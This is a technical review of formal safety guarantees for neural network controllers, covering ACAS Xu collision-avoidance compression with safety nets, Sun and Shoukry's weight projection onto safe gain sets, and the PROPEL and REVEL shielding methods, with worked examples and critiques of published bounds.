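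The search found unsafe encounters within a minute, and they still ended in near mid-air collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into danger. In another, the advisory switches from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing wraps from −180 to 180 degrees.

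Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below this range. Random simulation would probably have missed this collision. In 150 million simulated encounters with changing vertical separation, the fastest ownship in a collision was flying at 343 feet per second.

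The favourable assumptions make the collisions more worrying, since neither a slow pilot nor a noisy sensor can explain them. These assumptions also limit the proof, which doesn't cover an intruder that turns. An earlier analysis of a simplified system allowed for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, but fixed both aircraft's speeds. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so the collisions could come from the compression or from the table.

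### Falling back on the table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) combined the networks with a "safety net", an extract of the table for regions where the networks may be wrong. They divided the states into boxes with the table's grid points at the corners. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is also one the table gives for that box. A fast approximate verifier handled most boxes, and slower exact solvers tried the rest. Any box without a proof went into the safety net.

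This gives a guarantee between the grid points as well as on them, but the study covered only encounters at the same altitude with both speeds fixed, which left 304,000 boxes.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues published the first open-source version, for two simplified systems, HCAS (horizontal turns) and VCAS (climbs and descents). *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had introduced both as public stand-ins for ACAS X. Christensen and colleagues ran every network on every grid state and stored the errors, much as Majumdar and colleagues do. The last row of the table below gives the size of a plain array that stores each state's advisory in one byte.

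| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain array of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues report a reduction of one to three orders of magnitude by comparing their totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems, and for both, the plain array takes less memory than the safety net. Comparing against the array is fair because the networks also store only the choice of advisory and not the scores. The VCAS safety net is larger largely because its storage format uses about 280 bytes per exception. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

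Their guarantee covers only the grid points, and the system rounds the state to the nearest one in operation. With this rounding, the network reproduces a table that is also read by rounding, as Julian and colleagues describe for ACAS Xu, but not one that interpolates between grid points.

### Compressing the table exactly without a network

Boniol and colleagues compress the lookup tables without approximation. They write each grid position as a string of 30 bits and store the advisories in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and merges identical branches. The advisory is the same across large regions of the table, so many branches merge. The five ACAS Xu tables shrink from 944 MB each to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the diagrams return the right advisory at every grid position. On four embedded processors, the diagrams also ran 25 to 70 times faster than the networks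 on average.

The diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when it faces several intruders. Julian and colleagues also use them to average over uncertain sensor readings. Networks that reproduce the scores therefore keep an advantage over the diagrams, although a safety net built only from advisories does not. Decision diagrams may also suit some tables better than others, since Majumdar and colleagues argue that they still run out of memory for systems with more dimensions.

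Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states marked clear of conflict but only 57–70% of those that need a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from different versions of the table, since their five tables have about 450 million states in total and the one that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million. Even so, most states need no manoeuvre, so average accuracy can be high even when a network is often wrong about turns.

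They then checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables themselves and found that four fail on at least one table. A network that copied the tables perfectly would fail those four too, so a designer has to decide whether correct behaviour means matching the tables or satisfying the properties.

### What aviation regulators ask

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to bound how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data, to verify both the trained and the deployed model against their requirements, and to show stable behaviour throughout the intended operating conditions. Testing on a sample of inputs is not enough for a system as critical as collision avoidance.

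Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets the main objectives by construction. If the table is the requirement and a program has checked every grid state, the combined system has no errors left to bound. This is their reading of the guidance, not a decision by EASA. The argument also assumes the table is correct, so it would not rule out encounters like those Bak and Tran found if the table itself caused them.

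In June 2026, EASA proposed an update, which was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote. It splits the generalisation objective into a bound derived before testing and a check carried out afterwards. A safety net can pass the check, but Christensen and colleagues concede that the theoretical bounds are still too loose for large networks. A separate industry standard is also in preparation, and *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) uses ACAS Xu to work out how a developer might argue for compliance with it.

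Scale is another obstacle. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions in the ACAS Xu standard would take about 1.2 billion grid states for each part of the system, compared with 54,000 in HCAS. Each state would need checking, and the exceptions would have to fit in memory alongside the networks.

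## Projecting a network's weights so that the network itself meets the specification

A compressed controller needs a table of exceptions because training does not keep its network within safe limits. In the same year as NNSynth, *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) showed how to impose those limits on the network directly. The method computes which simple control laws are safe in each cell, then adjusts a trained network's weights until the network uses only those laws. The guarantee therefore applies to the network itself, which is the final controller.

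The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network computes a single affine function, $Kx + b$, over any set of states that activate the same hidden neurons. The network therefore divides the state space into finitely many linear regions, each with its own slopes $K$ and offset $b$. The entries of $K$ and $b$ are the gains, and each region has $m(n+1)$ of them for $n$ state variables and $m$ input components.

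### Finding safe sets of gains

Sun and Shoukry divide the state space into cells and the allowed gains into boxes. For each cell q and gain set P, they compute the states that the system can reach in one step,

$$\mathrm{Post}(q,P) = \{\, f(x,\, Kx+b) : x \in q,\ (K,b) \in P \,\},$$

where f describes the dynamics, here without noise. The exact set is hard to compute, so a reachability tool returns a larger one that contains it. The finite-state model then has a transition from q to every cell that this larger set touches.

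The search for safe gains works backwards from the obstacles. A cell is unsafe if every gain set has a transition into an obstacle. The algorithm treats unsafe cells as further obstacles and repeats until it finds no new unsafe cells. Every remaining cell has at least one gain set whose transitions all lead to other remaining cells.

Suppose a robot moves along a line from $x$ to $x + u$, and an obstacle begins at −2. One gain set, "forward", has slopes between 0 and 0.1 and offsets between 0.2 and 0.4. From the cell $[-3,-2.5]$ it leads to positions between −3.1 and −2.1, all clear of the obstacle. From the next cell, $[-2.5,-2]$, it can lead as far as −1.6, past the start of the obstacle. If "forward" is the only option, $[-2.5,-2]$ is therefore unsafe. Since $[-3,-2.5]$ can lead there, it becomes unsafe too, and so in turn does every cell behind it. Adding a "reverse" set, with the same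 slopes but offsets between −0.4 and −0.2, makes every cell safe again, because it leads from $[-2.5,-2]$ to positions between −3.15 and −2.2. "Forward" remains available everywhere except in the last cell before the obstacle.

This guarantee holds for all time and covers every piecewise-affine controller whose gains stay within the chosen set in each cell. But it requires bounded disturbances, so it cannot cover the Gaussian noise of the running example.

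### The weight projection

A trained network may have gains outside the safe set P for its cell. The network computes $u = W h(x) + b$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer. The projection changes only the output weights W and the bias b, so the linear regions, which the hidden layers determine, stay fixed. Within region i, the hidden layers compute a known affine function $A_i x + g_i$. The network's slopes there are $W A_i$ and its offset is $W g_i + b$. Both are linear in W and b, so requiring them to lie in P gives a set of linear inequalities.

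Among the weights that satisfy these inequalities, the projection should change the network's output as little as possible. Sun and Shoukry bound the change by

$$\max_{x \in q} \|\Delta W\, h(x) + \Delta b\|_1 \;\le\; \max_{v \in V} \sum_{i,j} |\Delta W_{ij}|\, h_j(v) + \sum_i |\Delta b_i|,$$

where V contains the vertices of the pieces into which the linear regions cut the cell. The inequality holds because the outputs of ReLU neurons are never negative. Checking the vertices is enough because h is affine on each piece, so the expression on the right reaches its maximum at a corner. Minimising this bound is a linear program:

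$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ t \quad \text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{i,j} s_{ij} h_j(v) + \sum_i r_i \le t \ \text{ for every } v \in V,\\
& |\Delta W_{ij}| \le s_{ij}, \quad |\Delta b_i| \le r_i,\\
& (W' A_i,\; W' g_i + b') \in P \ \text{ for every region } i \text{ that meets } q,
\end{aligned}$$

where $W' = W + \Delta W$ and $b' = b + \Delta b$.

For example, a network with one input $x$ has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x - 0.5)$, and its output is $u = h_1 + h_2$. On the cell $[0,1]$, its slope is 1 to the left of 0.5 and 2 to the right. If the safe set allows slopes from 0 to 1.5 and offsets from −1 to 1, the slope on the right must fall by at least 0.5.

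The vertices are 0, 0.5 and 1. The largest change occurs at $x = 1$, where $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, so the program minimises $|\Delta w_1| + 0.5\,|\Delta w_2| + |\Delta b|$. Reducing $w_2$ adds half as much to this objective as reducing $w_1$ by the same amount. Lowering $w_2$ from 1 to 0.5 solves the program and gives $u = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2$, with slopes of 1 and 1.5. The output is unchanged up to $x = 0.5$, after which it is lower than the original by an amount that grows to 0.25 at $x = 1$.

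Raising the bias by 0.125 as well would give a better projection. The output would then be 0.125 above the original on the left and 0.125 below it at $x = 1$, which halves the largest change. The program does not find this projection because it minimises a bound that adds the sizes of the two changes, even though they have opposite signs. The bound is unnecessary. The true change is affine on each piece, so its size also peaks at a vertex, and minimising that peak directly is a linear program too.

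The safety theorem assumes that the program has a solution, but it may not have one. If $h_1$ were inactive throughout the cell, the network's slope to the left of 0.5 would be zero for any output weights, so the program would have no solution if the safe set required slopes of at least 0.5. Adding a direct linear connection from input to output would solve this, because the network could then represent any affine function.

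To keep the projection small, Sun and Shoukry also bias training towards the safe set. In imitation learning they use only examples that the set allows, and in reinforcement learning they give a higher reward to inputs that it allows. They can alternate between training and projection, but in their experiments one projection at the end was enough.

### Why projection does not ensure arrival

The 2021 method handles reach-avoid tasks, but the projection guarantees only the "avoid" part. The robot is safe if no controller in the chosen set can drive it into an obstacle. To reach the goal, it must also make progress towards it, and a safe set can contain controllers that make none. In the example above, $u = 0.1x + 0.27$ belongs to the "forward" set, but a robot that starts at −2.7 receives an input of zero and never moves.

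Sun and Shoukry therefore build another graph, with a transition from one cell to another if some positions in the first can reach the second under some gains in the set. In each cell, they choose the safe gain set that lets the largest volume of positions move closer to the goal. This makes reaching the goal more likely, but the trained network may still produce the wrong gains.

A separate check can prove that the robot reaches the goal, by confirming that the trained network leads from every cell only to cells closer to the goal. If the check fails in a cell, the designer can retrain the network for that cell without changing the others, or try another gain set. Smaller cells and gain sets would also help, because once every controller in a set moves the robot closer to the goal, the projection also guarantees that the robot reaches it.

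### Joining the local networks

The method trains one small network per safe cell, or per group of cells with the same gain set. The global controller runs them all and multiplies each output by a gate, which is 1 if the state lies in that network's cell and 0 otherwise. The gates use step functions, so the controller's output can jump at cell borders, which a single lifted network's output cannot do.

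Switching between local networks is safe because each one keeps the system within the safe cells, and every safe cell has its own safe network. The published gates have a small flaw. The gates of neighboring cells both include the shared border, so both open there and the controller adds two inputs. Assigning each border to only one cell would fix this.

Sun and Shoukry tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. The robot moves at a constant speed, and the controller sets its turning rate. One workspace had 552 cells and 160 gain sets, and 400 of the cells were safe and had a path to the goal. Each local network had four hidden neurons. Collecting the expert's data took about six minutes, and training and projecting all the networks took another eight.

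The paper compares the projected controller with three ordinary networks trained on the same data, the largest with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. It reports starting positions from which each of these networks collided, while the projected controller avoided the obstacles from the same positions. All the projected controller's trajectories shown in the paper also reach the goal, but the evidence for this comes from simulation.

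### A library of networks for temporal logic tasks

In 2022, Sun and Shoukry extended the approach to noisy systems and to temporal logic tasks that become known only after training. They trained a library of networks in advance, up to one for each combination of cell and gain set, and projected each network onto its gain set. The training reward penalised control effort and the distance between the control input and the input that the centre of the gain set would give.

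When a task arrives, the planner builds a finite-state MDP whose choices are gain sets instead of single inputs. It calculates the transition probabilities from the centre of each cell, using the gains at the centre of each set. It then pairs the cells with the states of the task's automaton and runs the backward recursion described earlier for general formulas. This gives $\hat V_0(q,s)$, the highest satisfaction probability achievable in the finite-state model from cell q and automaton state s. For each time step, cell and automaton state, the planner stores the best gain set and runs the corresponding network from the library.

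The plan tracks the stage of the task, so the local networks need only the position, but the guarantee applies to the networks and the plan together. The plan is a lookup table with as many entries as the finite-state controller for the same grid, so this approach does not save memory.

The controller may also not need networks. The designer could apply the centre of the chosen gain set directly, which takes four numbers per cell for the wheeled robot, compared with 31 for a local network with six hidden neurons. A network can lower the cost by varying its gains within the set, but neither paper measures by how much.

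### The bound on the satisfaction probability

For every starting state x in cell q and automaton state s, Sun and Shoukry prove that

$$\big|\Pr(\text{the run meets } \varphi) - \hat V_0(q,s)\big| \;\le\; H Z \Delta,$$

where H is the horizon, Z the number of automaton states and Δ a bound on the error in one step:

$$\Delta = \max_i \Big[ (\Lambda_i + B_i L_i)\,\eta_q + B_i\, \mathcal{L}_X \sqrt{m(n+1)}\;\eta_P \Big].$$

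The maximum runs over all cells i, and $\eta_q$ and $\eta_P$ are the widths of the cells and the gain sets. Multiplied out, the expression has three terms:

| Term | Source of the error | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| $\Lambda_i \eta_q$ | The robot is not at the centre of its cell | $\Lambda_i$: sensitivity of the next-state distribution to the position |
| $B_i L_i \eta_q$ | The network's input changes within the cell | $B_i$: sensitivity of that distribution to the input; $L_i$: Lipschitz constant of the local networks |
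| $B_i\, \mathcal{L}_X \sqrt{m(n+1)}\;\eta_P$ | The network's gains differ from the centre of the gain set | $\mathcal{L}_X$: largest distance of any state from the origin |

Unlike NNSynth's theorem, which covers an average, this one covers each starting position separately. It also avoids the main weakness of lifting, since its bound goes to zero as both grids become finer. This happens because the controller can jump at the borders and $L_i$ is capped by the allowed gains.

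Sun and Shoukry do not calculate the bound for their experiments. For the noisy robot of the running example, with cells of side 0.5, the first term is about 0.72. Multiplying it by 16 steps and three automaton states gives 35, which is too large to guarantee anything. The third term is worse, at about 2,400 times the width of the gain sets. To bring it below 0.05, the designer would have to divide the range of each of the robot's six gains into intervals about 0.00002 wide.

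The factor Z is unnecessary because the automaton is deterministic and each landing position leads to only one automaton state. The published proof bounds the error for each automaton state separately and adds the bounds, which counts the same landing positions Z times.

The third term is large mainly because the gains multiply distances from the origin. The proof compares the network with the centre of its gain set only at the centre of the cell, so if the designer measured positions from that point, the slopes would drop out of the comparison and only the two offsets would matter. With total variation distance in place of the Lipschitz constants of the kernel, the whole bound for the robot becomes about $2.6\,(1+L) + 5.2\,\eta_P$. This is still too large to be useful on the published grid, but the finer grid needed to reduce it to 0.05 would now have a far more realistic size.

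Even the improved bound does not account for a possible advantage of affine control laws. The earlier robot that moves by $x + u$, now with noise, is an example. With the input $u = v - (x - c)$, where $c$ is the centre of its cell, its expected next position is $c + v$ from every position in the cell. The feedback cancels the error from treating the robot as if it stood at the centre, so the finite-state model is exact for this cell. The theorem instead adds the two effects, which doubles the error. A bound based on the combined movement could show that a network is easier to certify than a lookup table on the same grid.

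### The gap to the best possible controller

A second theorem compares the planner with the best controller of any kind, which may use any input and take the automaton state into account. Their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most $HZ(\Delta + \Delta^*)$, where

$$\Delta^* = \max_i \Big[ (\Lambda_i + B_i \mathcal{L}_P)\,\eta_q + 2 B_i\, \mathcal{L}_X \sqrt{m(n+1)}\;\eta_P \Big]$$

and $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the largest allowed gain. The designer never has to compute the best controller, which would be intractable.

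Sun and Shoukry leave out most of this proof. The result can hold only if the allowed gains can produce whatever input the best controller would use and the planner considers every gain set. To save time, their software can instead train a network on expert demonstrations and consider only the gain sets whose inputs are closest to that network's output, much like NNSynth's local search. The satisfaction bound still holds with this shortcut, because it compares the planner with its own finite-state model. But the optimality bound is no longer guaranteed, since the best gain set may be among those skipped.

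An adaptive version of the planner halves both grid sizes until the finite-state model gives a satisfaction probability of at least $p$ from every starting cell. The real system is then guaranteed to satisfy the specification with probability at least $p - HZ\Delta$.

### Unseen workspaces and the PiCar

To test the library, Sun and Shoukry trained 658 local networks for a wheeled robot in one workspace. Each network had six hidden neurons and was trained for 800 episodes. Training and projecting all of them took 2,368 seconds on one processor core, an average of 3.6 seconds each. Sun and Shoukry then gave the planner five new workspaces, and the robot reached the goal without a collision in the trajectories they show.

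In one of the new workspaces, the robot's 35-step path needed 28 networks that were not in the library. The planner started each from the closest existing network and trained it for 80 episodes, which took 10.5 seconds for all 28. The time per network fell about tenfold, in proportion to the number of episodes. Such short training is acceptable because the satisfaction bound depends on the projection, not on how well the network has learned. The short training may still affect the cost, which the paper does not report.

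They present the 10.5 seconds as evidence that the method suits real-time use. But a new workspace also requires a new plan, and in their scaling tests, planning alone took 70 seconds with 1,000 cells and 324 gain sets.

Both papers also report tests on the PiCar, a small robotic car that runs the networks on a Raspberry Pi while a motion-capture system tracks its position. In the 2021 paper, the car drove several laps of a track without hitting anything. In the 2022 paper, Sun and Shoukry removed part of an obstacle after the first lap, and the planner switched to a better route.

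The 2022 experiments also compared the planner with PEARL, a meta-reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses trial runs to infer the task it faces. Both were trained on four workspaces that differed only in the height of two obstacles. PEARL's controller was safe after two trial runs in a workspace it had trained on. In three new workspaces, it was still unsafe after 100 trial runs in each, while the planner completed the task in all three.

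The new workspaces were difficult for PEARL because gradual changes to a training route could not produce the routes they required around the obstacles. The planner could select different networks, but it also received a map of the obstacles and a model of the car, which PEARL did not. The result is good evidence for planning with a map, but it doesn't show much about whether the local networks are better than simpler controllers would be.

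### How the method scales

Both papers include a test with up to ten state variables. The times below cover constructing the finite-state model and, for the 2022 paper, choosing the gain sets, but not training.

| State variables | Cells (2021) | Time (2021) | Cells (2022) | Time (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 1.3 s | 324 | 3.9 s |
| 4 | 276 | 5.3 s | 1,296 | 20 s |
| 6 | 1,104 | 46 s | 4,096 | 133 s |
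| 8 | 4,416 | 578 s | 16,384 | 470 s |
| 10 | 17,664 | 10,099 s | 59,049 | 2,024 s |

The 2022 test handled ten dimensions in 34 minutes, but with a much coarser grid of three cells per axis, compared with 18 in two dimensions. Keeping 18 per axis would have required 3.6 trillion cells. The test system is also unusually simple. Its next state is the present state plus a linear function of two inputs, so apart from noise it can only move within a two-dimensional plane, however many state variables it has.

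Doubling the number of cells from 552 to 1,104 quadrupled the time needed to build the transition graph, from 82 to 333 seconds, although Sun and Shoukry write in the 2021 paper that running time grows linearly with the number of cells. In the 2022 tests, using about four times as many cells made choosing the gain sets take nearly 18 times as long. Both results fit quadratic growth, which one would expect if the program compares every pair of cells.

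### Enumerating the linear regions

Before solving the linear program, the projection has to find every linear region that intersects the cell. For one hidden layer, each neuron contributes one boundary, and N neurons in n dimensions create at most $\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{N}{k}$ regions. A local network with six neurons and three state variables has at most 42 regions. Increasing the number of neurons to 64 raises the limit to about 44,000, and also increasing the number of state variables to ten raises it to about 180 billion.

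This explains why the problem is easy according to some results and hard according to others. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer, verification by region takes polynomial time in the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of state variables, stays fixed. The same holds for two-level lattice networks, which are built from minima and maxima of affine functions. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove that if the number of state variables can grow too, even counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is intractable under standard assumptions. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard.

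Faster software may now make it feasible to project larger local networks. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, enumerate the regions of deep networks by crossing from each region to its neighbours. The regions of one layer form independent branches for the next, so many processors can work at once without sharing a queue. Their program was over 150 times faster than competing tools. They use it to prove stability, but the projection needs the same regions and vertices.

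Alternatively, the designer can make the network affine across the whole cell, which leaves only one region to check. The POLICE algorithm does this for a single convex region by adjusting the network's biases, and *mPOLICE* (2025) extends it to several regions by giving each its own pattern of active neurons. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr make a policy affine around the unsafe set so that they can guarantee a linear safety constraint without a model of the system, even where inertia delays the effect of the control input. Their proof covers deterministic systems, and they demonstrate the method on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

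### Repairing networks and combining policies

Research on repairing networks uses similar mathematics. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses one set of weights to decide which neurons are active and another to compute the output. Changing a layer in the second set leaves the linear regions fixed, so repairing a layer before the output layer is also a linear program. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) repairs controllers with the two-level lattice architecture. It solves two convex optimisation problems to correct the behaviour at one unsafe state while preserving safety on a set of states that the designer has already verified.

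The repair method of Kresse and colleagues avoids linear regions because its controllers are constant on each cell, and it adds the corrections as a separate circuit. One simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not rule out a collision. A 42-second repair that changed 39 cells was enough to certify it. Their experiments also show that working backwards from the obstacles, as Sun and Shoukry do, saves time. On a cruise-control task, repair took 163 seconds when the program did not record states from which a collision was unavoidable, 29 seconds when it learned them along the way, and 3 seconds when it knew them all in advance.

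New obstacles can also invalidate an existing proof of safety. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a network with a barrier certificate, a function that is positive on unsafe states and never rises above zero as the system runs. When an obstacle appears, they first try to repair the certificate near it with a linear program, without changing the controller. If that fails, they adjust the controller too, and as a last resort they retrain both in the affected area.

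Switching is harder here than with Sun and Shoukry's safe cells because the old and new certificates may not match at the border of the repaired area. Lv and colleagues therefore check that the certificate's value stays within its limit whenever the system enters or leaves that area. Their method succeeded in every test on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, and lowered the average reward by 16.2%. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long on average when it worked.

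Other researchers have kept a planner that chooses among networks but replaced the projection. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trains a network for each stage of a task, together with a certificate that bounds the network's probability of success, and combines these bounds along the route. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains policies to cross individual rooms and synthesises a planner that chooses among them. It estimates each policy's chance of success from a simpler learned model, so its guarantee depends on a bound on that model's error.

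## Projecting onto programs and piecewise-linear controllers

PROPEL and REVEL project a network onto a short program or a few linear control laws. Neither needs a grid of cells, whereas Sun and Shoukry's weight projection needs both a grid and a safe set of gains for each cell. NNSynth took its loop from these two earlier methods and is their finite-state counterpart.

### Mirror descent over policies

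The aim is to find the program with the lowest expected cost J. Gradient descent on the program itself rarely works, because a program has branches and a discrete structure, so a small change may be impossible or have no effect. A network has no such problem. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses mirror descent, which leaves the class of programs for each gradient step and then returns to it:

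$$h_t = \pi_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla J(\pi_{t-1}), \qquad \pi_t = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \|\pi - h_t\|^2.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the small class of programs, $\eta$ the step size and $h_t$ a controller in a larger class that also contains networks. The first equation improves the current program without worrying about its form. The second finds the program closest to the result. (Mirror descent also allows other measures of distance.)

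Suppose a controller must choose inputs for two situations, and the small class contains only controllers that apply the same input in both. The ideal inputs are 1 and 3, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors, with the second situation weighted nine times as heavily as the first. A trained network can output 1 and 3 exactly. Projecting that network once gives the average, 2, which has a loss of 10, but the best constant input is 2.8, which has a loss of 3.6.

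Mirror descent finds this better input. From a constant input of 0, a gradient step with $\eta = 0.05$ leads to inputs of 0.1 and 2.7, and projection averages them to 1.4. The next rounds give 2.1, 2.45 and 2.63, halving the distance to 2.8 each time. Mirror descent does better than projecting a finished network once because it computes each gradient at a controller from the small class, and that gradient reflects which errors hurt performance most, information the finished network no longer contains.

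### PROPEL's racing programs

PROPEL approximates the gradient step by keeping the program fixed and adding a small network to its output. It trains the network by reinforcement learning, then projects the combined controller back onto a program by imitation. It searches for a program that reproduces the combined controller's actions and, as in DAgger, adds examples from the states that the program visits.

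The programs switch between standard PID controllers, which correct an error based on its size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. One program for a racing car's accelerator sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is within 0.011 of the centre of the track.

The experiments used five tracks in the TORCS racing simulator, with 25 training runs per track. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash. A dash means more than half the runs crashed. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the algorithm that trained the networks.

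| | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| DDPG network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| Program imitating that network once | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PROPEL, starting from the network | 98 (12%) | 108 (8%) | 140 (48%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
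| PROPEL, starting from the hand-written controller | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |

The third and fourth rows start from the same networks, so the difference between them is the effect of repeating the loop. Repeating it cuts lap times by 10–15% on the three easier tracks but makes no difference on the two hardest, where most of the networks crash. PROPEL's success on those two depends on its slow but reliable hand-written controller.

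The programs also transferred better than the networks to tracks they had not trained on. PROPEL's programs usually finished a lap in 10 of the 20 pairs of training and test tracks, and the networks did so in 2.

The only property the paper proves about these programs is that the accelerator command changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next if the last six readings of engine speed hardly vary. The solver Z3, which decides whether logical formulas can be true, confirmed this in 0.49 seconds. But smooth acceleration doesn't guarantee that the car stays on the track, and PROPEL's loop includes no check that would guarantee it.

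### The invariant test

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, added such a check to create REVEL. Its controller combines a network f with a piecewise-linear controller g, called the shield, and an inductive invariant $\phi$. The invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while g is in control. This must hold for everything the environment might do, so the designer needs a function $P^\#(s,u)$ that gives all possible next states. The combined controller is

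$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^\#(s, f(s)) \subseteq \phi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, take a system with one state variable that moves from x to $1.5x + u + w$. The input u lies between −1 and 1, and the disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1. The state starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and any state below −3 or above 3 is unsafe.

The shield $g(x) = -x$ respects the input limit as long as x is between −1 and 1. The next state is then $0.5x + w$, which is at most 0.6 from zero, so the interval $[-1,1]$ is an inductive invariant. Suppose the state is 0.8 and the network outputs −0.5. The next state would be between 0.6 and 0.8, so the controller applies that input. If the network outputs 0, the next state would be between 1.1 and 1.3, outside the invariant, so the shield applies −0.8 instead.

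A state of 1.3 is still far from the unsafe region, but checking only that the next state is safe is not enough. From a state of 2, the worst disturbances push the system past 3 within five steps, even with full correction at every step. The invariant excludes such states, which are safe now but from which the controller may be unable to keep the system safe.

The first shield is more cautious than it needs to be. With the weaker law $g(x) = -\tfrac{5}{9}x$, the next state is $\tfrac{17}{18}x + w$. From $x = 1.8$ this is at most $1.7 + 0.1 = 1.8$, so the invariant grows to $[-1.8, 1.8]$. The network may now apply an input of 0 at $x = 0.8$, which a fixed shield would have kept blocking throughout training.

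### Updating the shield

REVEL improves its shield with the same loop as PROPEL. It first lifts the shield into a network by imitation, then trains the network by reinforcement learning. Neither step can make the combined controller unsafe, because safety depends only on g and $\phi$. In the projection step, REVEL then searches for a new shield that behaves more like the combined controller.

To update its piecewise-linear shield, REVEL picks one of the shield's regions, cuts it in two with a plane, and fits a linear control law to each half. It keeps the resulting shield if that shield imitates the combined controller more closely than the best one so far.

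Each linear law also has to be safe. REVEL starts with a box of gains around the current law and trims it until a verifier can prove that every law in the box is safe. The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which tracks a simple set, such as a box, that contains every reachable state. REVEL then takes one gradient step towards the network's behaviour, moves the gains back into the box of safe gains if necessary, and computes a new box. Sun and Shoukry also prove safety for whole boxes of gains, but they do so in advance for every cell, while REVEL only does so for the boxes it computes during training.

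### Ten benchmarks

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with three baselines: DDPG with a penalty for violations; constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected number of violations low; and a version of REVEL that never updates its shield. The table shows the average number of violations per training run and the time REVEL spent on each part of its loop.

| Benchmark | DDPG violations | CPO violations | Training the network | Updating the shield |
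|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| Road, two dimensions | 113 | 71 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12 | 1 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 119 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
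| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

REVEL's proofs rule out safety violations, and this guarantee rarely made the controller perform much worse. Its cost was similar to or lower than DDPG's on seven benchmarks, and it was lower than CPO's on four and slightly higher on two.

The case for updating the shield is weaker. REVEL had a lower cost than the fixed shield on four benchmarks, by a wide margin on the noisy road and the mountain car. On the other six, the updates had no clear benefit, although they usually took most of the computing time. REVEL synthesised five shields per run, and on the two-dimensional noisy road each took about 85 minutes. Verifying the networks directly would have been even slower, since the tools available at the time could not verify even one within half an hour.

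### What REVEL's proof covers

REVEL's safety guarantee applies to the network, the invariant test and the shield used together. The shield would also be safe alone, but the network would not. In NNSynth, by contrast, the designer can delete the network after synthesis. REVEL's guarantee also covers every controller used during training, which matters when a robot learns in the real world.

In the experiments, the proofs cover only a fixed number of steps from any state in $\phi$. The count restarts whenever a network input passes the test, because that input leads back into $\phi$. However, the shield could supply the inputs for more consecutive steps than the proof covers.

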